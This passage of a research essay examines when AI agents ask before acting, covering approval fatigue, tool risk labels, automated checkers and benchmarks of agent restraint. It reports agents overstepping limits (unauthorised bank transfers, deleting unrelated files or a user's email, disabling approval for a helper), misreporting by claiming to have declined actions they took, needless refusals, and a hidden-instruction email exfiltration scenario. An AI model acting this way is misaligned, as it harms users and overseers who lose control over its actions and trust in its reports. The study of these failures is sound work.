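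An agent that treats doing nothing as always safe would get the first case wrong. But an agent that acts whenever a deadline is close would be easy to defraud, since fraudsters invent deadlines to stop people from checking. A stranger's demand for payment within ten minutes should raise the agent's estimate of *p*, but a deadline in the shop's published terms needn't.

### How many questions would a careful rule ask?

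Classifying actions in more detail doesn't necessarily lead to fewer questions. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of 1,209 recordings without attacks, their more detailed rule would have produced 1,904 questions, nine more than the simple read-or-write rule. The two rules produced the same number of questions in 1,196 of the recordings. The results didn't support the hypothesis they had considered, that their rule would reduce the burden.

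Under either rule, the agents would have stopped to ask before more than a fifth of their 8,761 tool calls. Under the detailed rule, only 119 of the 770 tasks the agents originally completed successfully would have run without a question. At an illustrative $0.50 a question, that rule would cost about $0.79 per task. Under a third rule, which required questions only before actions rated as severe, the agents would have asked 1,087 times, but the rule would also have paused fewer attacks.

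These counts are projections. Waghmare and Sufi allowed no budget for actions that someone could compensate for, so a principal who set one would have been asked fewer questions.

### Approving without reading

Frequent questions also make people worse at answering them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the earlier figure of 93%. Neither figure measures *q*.

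For an experiment in the same article, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

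In the email example, asking prevents an average loss of $1.53 at *q* = 0.17, which is still more than the $0.50 it costs to ask. At *q* = 0.05, it prevents $0.45, so asking is no longer worth it. The cost of asking may also fall, because clicking without reading takes only a second, but the agent still has to wait for someone to click.

The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own affairs. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose. They were also approving technical commands, which are harder to read than an email to a shop. The decline during a session might come from tiredness as much as from habit. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing permission prompts with an automated check. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of obviously dangerous commands, so it would be unwise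 to assume a catch rate of 80% for any question that appears dozens of times a day.

Because of the decline, an unnecessary question takes time and also makes later questions less valuable. If 50 questions about file edits lower *q* from 0.17 to 0.05, they reduce the value of the next question about an email by $1.08. An agent that considers each question separately will overlook this effect and ask too often.

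Many users turn the agent's questions off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, so users in those sessions don't see even the questions worth asking.

### Alternatives to confirmation

Asking for confirmation is only one way to reduce the expected loss. Other precautions affect different parts of the rule, so they suit actions with different properties.

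| Precaution | What it changes | Property it mainly addresses | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a whole plan | Spreads one *c* over many actions | Binding | Details that nobody knows yet |
| A budget | Limits *L* for spending | Binding | Promises and disclosures |
| Delayed sending | Raises *d* | Reversibility | Messages that nobody checks |
| A dry run | Lowers *p* and raises *q* | Reversibility | How other people will react |
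| A backup | Raises *d* and lowers *r* | Reversibility | Anything outside the saved copy |
| An automated check | Catches mistakes without a person | Reversibility | Whether the principal agrees |

**Approving a whole plan.** In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reviews and edits the agent's steps before it takes any of them. Anthropic finds that users tend to care most about the overall strategy, and users reject 39% of plans compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests they read plans more carefully, although plans may also contain more to disagree with. If a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of being unwanted, there is a 64% chance that at least one is unwanted, so reading the plan once is easier to justify than answering 20 questions.

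An agent may still need to confirm an important email before sending it, even if the principal has approved the overall plan. For example, a principal who has agreed to complain to a shop and buy a replacement hasn't yet seen what the complaint will say.

A principal can use the $12.50 threshold to set a rough spending limit. If a question costs $0.50 and the principal would catch 80% of mistakes, an agent that is wrong one time in 20 could make non-refundable purchases of up to $12.50 without asking. If the principal catches only 13.6%, the limit rises to about $74, because asking prevents fewer mistakes. A principal who thinks that limit is too high should look for a safeguard that catches more mistakes than approval prompts they barely read.

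If delaying the email raises *d* from 0.1 to 0.8, the benefit of asking falls from $7.20 to $1.60, but the agent should still ask. The delay could replace the question only if the principal caught about 94% of mistakes before the message went out, and few people check an outbox that reliably. A delay can also protect the recipient, but only if the principal cancels the message.

**Dry runs.** In a dry run, the agent shows what an action would do without doing it, for example by listing the 400 files that a clean-up would delete. The principal may notice a folder of photographs in the list, which the question "Delete old files?" would not have revealed. The agent may notice it too, and then it doesn't need to ask. Anthropic's automated check uses a related method. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it looks at what would be lost, and before an upload of code, it looks at whether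 the destination is public or private.

A backup makes many file edits easy to undo, so an agent can make them without asking. But in Waghmare and Sufi's replay, simulated backups removed only one of the 1,904 questions, because only one file change in the ordinary tasks met their conditions for a private backup. A programmer's agent, which edits files all day, would benefit far more.

The software that Anthropic now uses by default to check commands blocked 89% of the dangerous ones in the experiment with paid testers, and it didn't get worse as sessions went on. It can replace a tired person who is looking for obvious damage, but it can't agree to a contract for the principal. In Anthropic's earlier tests, most of the misses the company examined happened because the software misjudged whether the user had really consented.

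Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends that Claude prepare payment requests and leave a person to release them. Its sample instruction applies this even when someone says they have already approved the payment. Anthropic adds that an instruction doesn't enforce anything, so if an agent must never make payments, developers should give it a tool that can queue payments but can't move money. The person who releases the payment then makes the commitment, and doing so takes a more deliberate action than dismissing a prompt.

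These precautions do little to protect a stranger if the principal wants the action. The same sample instruction offers more protection. Under it, Claude must never send a message in a person's name unless that person has read and approved it or the message says that an assistant wrote it. Claude also must not even draft a message that hides a person's absence from someone who relies on them, whether or not the principal would approve it.

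## How well do tool labels and trained models apply the line?

Software can pause an agent before a risky action only if it can recognise the risk. A tool's developer can label the tool in advance, but one label has to cover everything the tool can do. A model can also classify each action as it comes up. It can then distinguish a question about opening hours from an offer to settle a complaint, but it may make mistakes.

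### Four hints from the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard under which a server program offers tools and a client program calls them for the agent. Since March 2025, developers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. A post on the project's blog explains what the hints mean and how a client might use them (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

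| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Possible use by the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't change its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True | Check the output for malicious text |

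If a developer leaves the hints out, the client should assume by default that the tool might destroy something or reach the outside world. In practice, many servers have no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

The destructive hint distinguishes destroying from adding, so it doesn't measure reversibility. Sending a complaint only adds a message, so a developer could honestly mark an email tool as non-destructive even though nobody can recall the email. Moving a file to a bin removes it from its folder, but anyone with access to the bin can put it back. A draft of the Model Context Protocol blog post discussed a separate "reversible" hint to distinguish the bin from permanent deletion, but the published version doesn't mention it.

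The idempotent hint helps with the narrower problem of duplicate payments, which can happen when an agent restarts from a checkpoint. It doesn't show whether anyone can undo the first payment.

The open-world hint comes closest to showing whether a tool can affect third parties, but it covers reading as well as sending. Model Context Protocol's developer documentation gives web search as an example of an open-world tool, and an email tool would get the same label. The draft post also discussed an "egress" hint for tools that can send data out. Even that hint might miss effects on people inside a company, because "external" can mean anything outside the company's network. A tool that posts to a company's own chat, where Shane Mac's agent published his bank balances, could therefore count as closed-world.

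None of the hints shows whether an action is binding. In the laptop example, the tools for sending the complaint, ordering the replacement and posting the review could all have the same labels: not read-only, not destructive, not idempotent, and open-world. A client would ask before all three actions if its rule covered every open-world change, and before none of them if it covered only destructive changes. Under either rule, it would treat a €900 order the same way as a question about opening hours.

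Whoever runs a server can also deliberately mislabel its tools. When developers were discussing the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call all the labels hints and require clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. If an unknown server wrongly labels a tool "read-only", the user could lose files, whereas an unfounded warning only leads to an unnecessary question.

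### How the hints compare with a hand-made registry

Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into their own five reversibility classes to test how much the hints leave out. Read-only tools became R0 (no effect), and all other open-world tools became R4 (irreversible). Of the remaining closed-world tools, non-destructive ones became R1 (restorable) and destructive ones became R3 (hard to recover). No combination of hints could produce R2, the class for actions that someone can compensate for.

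They then compared the results with their own draft registry for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. The two differed for 118 tools, or 24.5%.

| Draft registry class | Tools compared | Hints gave the same class |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 303 | 280 |
| R1, restorable | 28 | 7 |
| R2, compensable | 13 | 0 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 3 |
| R4, irreversible | 98 | 73 |

Most of the agreement comes from tools that only read. The hints matched the registry for only 10 of the 80 tools in the three middle classes. Accurate hints matter most for these tools, since a client can safely let an agent read a receipt and should obviously stop it from destroying a database.

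An agent that followed the hints could use 20 tools without asking even though the registry requires approval for them, and it would have to ask before using 41 tools that don't need approval under the registry. Ten of the 20 had a read-only hint but were rated irreversible in the registry.

The registry could be wrong in any of these cases. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, 75 of the resulting 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Neither set of ratings is known to be correct, so the 51% match rate doesn't measure accuracy. AI helped to produce both sets. The sample included every tool in R1 and R2 but only about a tenth of those in R0. One AI suggestion rated a browser's search tool as having no effect, although the tool can save its results to a file.

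### Risk that depends on the whole session

Even a perfect label describes a tool in isolation. In an example from the Model Context Protocol, whether a tool that searches emails is safe depends on what other tools the agent has. The danger comes from combining what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an instruction that an attacker hides in a calendar event may lead it to read the user's mail and send it out.

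Waghmare and Sufi's rule for web visits deals with part of this problem because it becomes stricter once the agent has read data. It paused all 29 attack actions they could identify, while a rule that stopped only severe actions paused nine. But its whole advantage over a simple read-or-write rule came from web visits, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch other kinds of attack.

### A score for each action

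*POLAR* (October 2026) replaces yes-or-no labels with a score between 0 and 1. A person first lists how each tool's effects can be reversed and how confident they are in each entry. Before the agent changes anything, the software searches this list for steps that would undo the change, and scores each step:

- An exact inverse gets the full confidence weight, *w*.
- An inverse that works only under some condition gets *w* if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
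- A compensating step gets *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* is the share that nobody can recover.
- An action that permanently uses something up, or has an effect outside the system, gets 0.

The score for a sequence π is the lowest score of any step *u* in it, φ(π) = min φ(*u*). The software blocks anything below 0.80. Suppose the confidence weight for cancelling a flight is 0.95. If cancelling would lose 10%, the flight scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the agent may book it. If cancelling would lose 30%, the flight scores 0.665 and the software blocks the booking. If the agent also has to send an email, the sequence scores zero whatever the cancellation loss.

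That zero counts every effect on a third party as irreversible, so the score doesn't measure third-party effects separately from reversibility. For example, a harmless message to a friend scores the same as a wire transfer to a stranger.

The researchers tested the method with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the strongest model's score fell from 0.660 to 0.541. On the shop's tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

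One likely reason is that a customer who asks for an irreversible change usually wants it. The score measures whether someone can recover from the change, not whether the customer authorised it. The tested version also refuses instead of asking. The researchers built another version that asks the customer to confirm, but they have no verified comparison of its results. The task scores don't directly show how much harm either approach would prevent.

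### Twelve classes for banks

Financial firms need categories that a compliance department can check. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft made public in October, proposes 12 such categories. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Search a policy | Not applicable |
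| A2 Analyse | Run a simulation | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Full |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest an escalation | Full |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within limits | Block a card | Partly reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
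| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible and adds to risk |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Adds to what the agent can do |

Hsu and colleagues say reversibility organises the list, but it doesn't fully explain the order. Blocking a card is easier to reverse than notifying a customer, yet it comes later. Regulatory filings stand out partly because their legal effect is close to binding, and the last two classes concern how much power the agent has. Combining these concerns makes the list more useful than a strict ranking by reversibility would be, but it doesn't show how to weigh them in a new case.

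A bank using the scheme would specify which classes an agent may and may not use. It would also have to check combinations of agents. One agent might retrieve account details, another prepare a payment and a third submit it, together moving money that none of them could move alone. Hsu and colleagues haven't yet reported tests of how reliably different banks would sort the same actions.

### From a written rule to trained behaviour

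A model can account for details that a label misses, but it first has to learn which actions need approval. Developers usually turn a rule into practice cases, such as an agent with a full shopping basket and no clear instruction to buy. The model attempts each case several times. A person or another model grades each attempt against the rule, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

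OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes teaching the model OpenAI's Model Spec through a large and varied set of examples. OpenAI also penalises unauthorised actions during training on other tasks. It trains the model to take care with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, which is a list in the agent's instructions of when to stop for confirmation.

Graders reward what the model does, whatever cue it relied on. If they reward asking only in practice cases that involve sending an email, the model could learn to ask when an action is permanent, when it has an outside recipient, or just when the word "send" appears. If graders penalise only missing questions, an agent that asks about everything will get full marks, so the practice cases also need to include actions that the agent should take without asking.

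### AgentAbstain's paired tasks

A good test of restraint has to catch unnecessary refusals and questions as well as actions the agent shouldn't take. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The changed detail might be a missing amount, two conflicting instructions, a broken tool or unusually high stakes.

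An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act can't average more than 25%. Of the 17 models tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

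The two leading models made different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and held back on 65.4% of those where it should have held back. Opus 4.7 completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. Most models leaned towards acting, with averages of 80.6% for completing tasks and 59.1% for holding back.

In the high-stakes category, no model got more than 53.3% of pairs right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got only 6.7%. Three models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, tried to make a $5,000,000 bank transfer and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. In other cases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing, then made unauthorised $500 transfers anyway.

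Sometimes an agent acted first and objected afterwards. Given contradictory instructions for rebooking a flight, seven models cancelled the existing booking before pointing out the contradiction. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then reported that it had declined, so a user who read only the final message would think that nothing had happened.

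Liu and colleagues also compared tasks that change something, such as sending an email, with tasks that only require a report. When models should have held back, they did so correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that change something and 61.8% of the report tasks. Models evidently weren't more careful when a task would change something. The comparison doesn't separate reversible changes from irreversible ones, so the models might still respond to whether a change is permanent.

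### Exceeding authority in 19.2% of runs

The Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon study, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), tests the slightly different question of whether agents take actions that their instructions don't authorise. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of unauthorised actions. An agent that completes the task still fails the test if it takes one of those actions, as with the unauthorised forum post.

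The overall rate of 19.2% comes from 6,864 runs. Rates for individual set-ups ranged from 10.5% for one of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. Ability didn't explain the difference, since both models completed about 95% of their tasks. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high barely changed the overall rate, from 19.3% to 19.1%.

The researchers also wrote 91 pairs of tasks in which the unauthorised action caused direct harm to safety or privacy in one version but not in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped clearly less often in the harmful versions.

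In another 87 pairs, agents overstepped more often when the temptation was innocent (23.5%) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). Developers have worked hard to make models resist planted instructions, which may explain part of the gap.

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the rest, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the type of task and other factors. Asking may not have prevented the violations, though, because an agent that is being careful in a given run may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also answered every question consistently, whereas people who approve dozens of prompts a day get tired and less consistent.

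### What happens when the prompt states the limits

An agent can look much better at recognising limits when the prompt spells them out. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested coding agents on harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Claude Code went beyond the task in 17.1% of scenarios without the statement, for instance by deleting unrelated files, and in none of the same scenarios with it.

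Qu and colleagues conclude that the agent was matching its actions to the statement instead of working out the limits from the task. One clear sentence from the user may therefore prevent many mistakes. But a test that includes such a sentence measures how well a model follows a stated limit, and users who type "deal with this laptop" don't state one.

The design of the surrounding product may matter too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a research review, reports that in the same study OpenHands, which asks before continuing, took far fewer unrequested actions than more permissive products such as Claude Code. The Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon researchers also used OpenHands, but their three products had similar average rates, between 18.1% and 19.7%. OpenHands' advantage may therefore depend on the tasks or the product's setup.

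*SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless coding tasks, close to the other study's 19.2%. The match is probably a coincidence, since the two studies used different tasks.

### What OpenAI's system cards report

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and project-management software. OpenAI deliberately made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but every task had a safe solution. The table gives the percentage of unwanted outcomes for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, with and without the written confirmation policy.

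| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

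The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. It had much less effect on Astra, which did better without the policy than Sol did with it. Astra seems to have already learned much of what the policy says.

The table can't show which of the three properties the models respond to, because the rates depend partly on how hard OpenAI made each kind of mistake to avoid, and a transaction can be irreversible as well as binding. The categories loosely resemble the properties, with destruction standing for irreversibility, transactions for binding, and communication for third-party reach. On that reading, both models do best on irreversibility and worst on binding.

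Asking is also useless if the agent doesn't wait for a real answer. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where it could attack systems outside the exercise. According to OpenAI, Astra often tried to ask for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning shows it had recognised the messages as automated.

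In another simulation, based on OpenAI employees' past coding tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge code. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. Someone could turn approval back on in seconds, and Astra promised nothing to anyone by turning it off. The change might therefore pass all three tests, even though it means the agent no longer has to ask before later actions.

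OpenAI's January 2025 system card for Operator reports that, across 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that required it. Astra's table counts what went wrong rather than how often the agent asked, so comparing the two doesn't show how much agents have improved since then.

### Questions that nobody needed

An agent that asked before every step would do very well on most of these measures. Operator's 92% doesn't account for unnecessary questions. Astra's table doesn't either, so an agent with a low rate of unwanted outcomes there could still ask so many questions that it is tiresome to use.

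AgentAbstain comes closest to measuring both too little caution and too much, because an overly cautious agent fails the version of a task that it should complete. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 23.5% of those tasks and Gemini 3 Flash failed 8.3%, but Gemini held back correctly much less often. Some of the failures may be needless questions or refusals, while others may come from difficulty with the task itself. A developer who wanted the rate of needless asking would have to count needless questions separately.

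OpenAI measured both kinds of mistake for Auto-review, a separate model that approves or blocks some of an agent's actions. The company edited records of agents' work to create actions that the reviewer should reject. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests from employees' agents to see how many the reviewer would block. Researchers could similarly count the questions an agent asks in a normal week, then ask users which ones they had wanted.

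### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue's agent deleted her email in February 2026, although her instruction covered both archiving and deleting and ended "don't action until I tell you to", according to SmarterArticles. The agent could have complied by waiting, without assessing whether deletion was serious or reversible.

The agent failed to keep the instruction, which had apparently dropped out of the model's working memory. Better training on which actions are irreversible might have helped by giving the agent a second reason to stop. But it wouldn't have helped with archiving, which she had also told the agent not to do, because archiving is easy to undo.

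The agent later said that it remembered the instruction, but this is poor evidence of what happened, because a model can produce a plausible account of its earlier behaviour from whatever is in its context, including her question.

OpenAI found a related weakness in its always-on agents, dots. It gave each agent a task, a series of related tasks, and then a final one, often changing what the agent was allowed to do without telling it directly. The agent moderately exceeded its limits in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and in 19.7% with ten. Yue had stated her rule outright, while these agents had to infer the changes, but in both cases the agent had to apply the right limits after a lot of other work.

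A label could have protected Yue better than a reminder. If the mail program had required her to confirm every deletion with a click, her protection wouldn't have depended on what the agent remembered. The label would only have had to identify deletion, which even the protocol's destructive hint can do.

### What no test has separated

None of these tests shows whether a model stops because an action is irreversible, because it binds the principal or because it affects a third party. AgentAbstain varies whether there is a reason to hold back, and the Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon study varies whether an unauthorised action causes direct harm. OpenAI sorts its results by type of outcome, but a purchase differs from a deletion in many ways besides these three properties.

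Separating the three properties would require versions of the same task that change one property at a time. If the task is to reserve a meeting room, researchers could vary whether anyone can cancel the reservation, whether it commits the principal to pay, and whether it displaces a colleague who had already booked. That gives eight versions, including one where the agent should make the reservation without asking. The instruction, the price on the screen and the name of the tool would stay the same, so that the model couldn't rely on a word such as "delete" or "buy".

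If the agent asked in nearly every version where the booking couldn't be cancelled, and seldom in the others, it would probably be responding to permanence. If it asked mainly when a colleague would lose the room, it would more likely be responding to the effect on third parties. It might also ask only when two properties occur together, which would be hard to notice in a test built from emails and non-refundable tickets.

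Researchers would then have to repeat the test with other tasks, such as editing a shared document or ordering a part, because a model might have learned a rule that applies only to meeting rooms.
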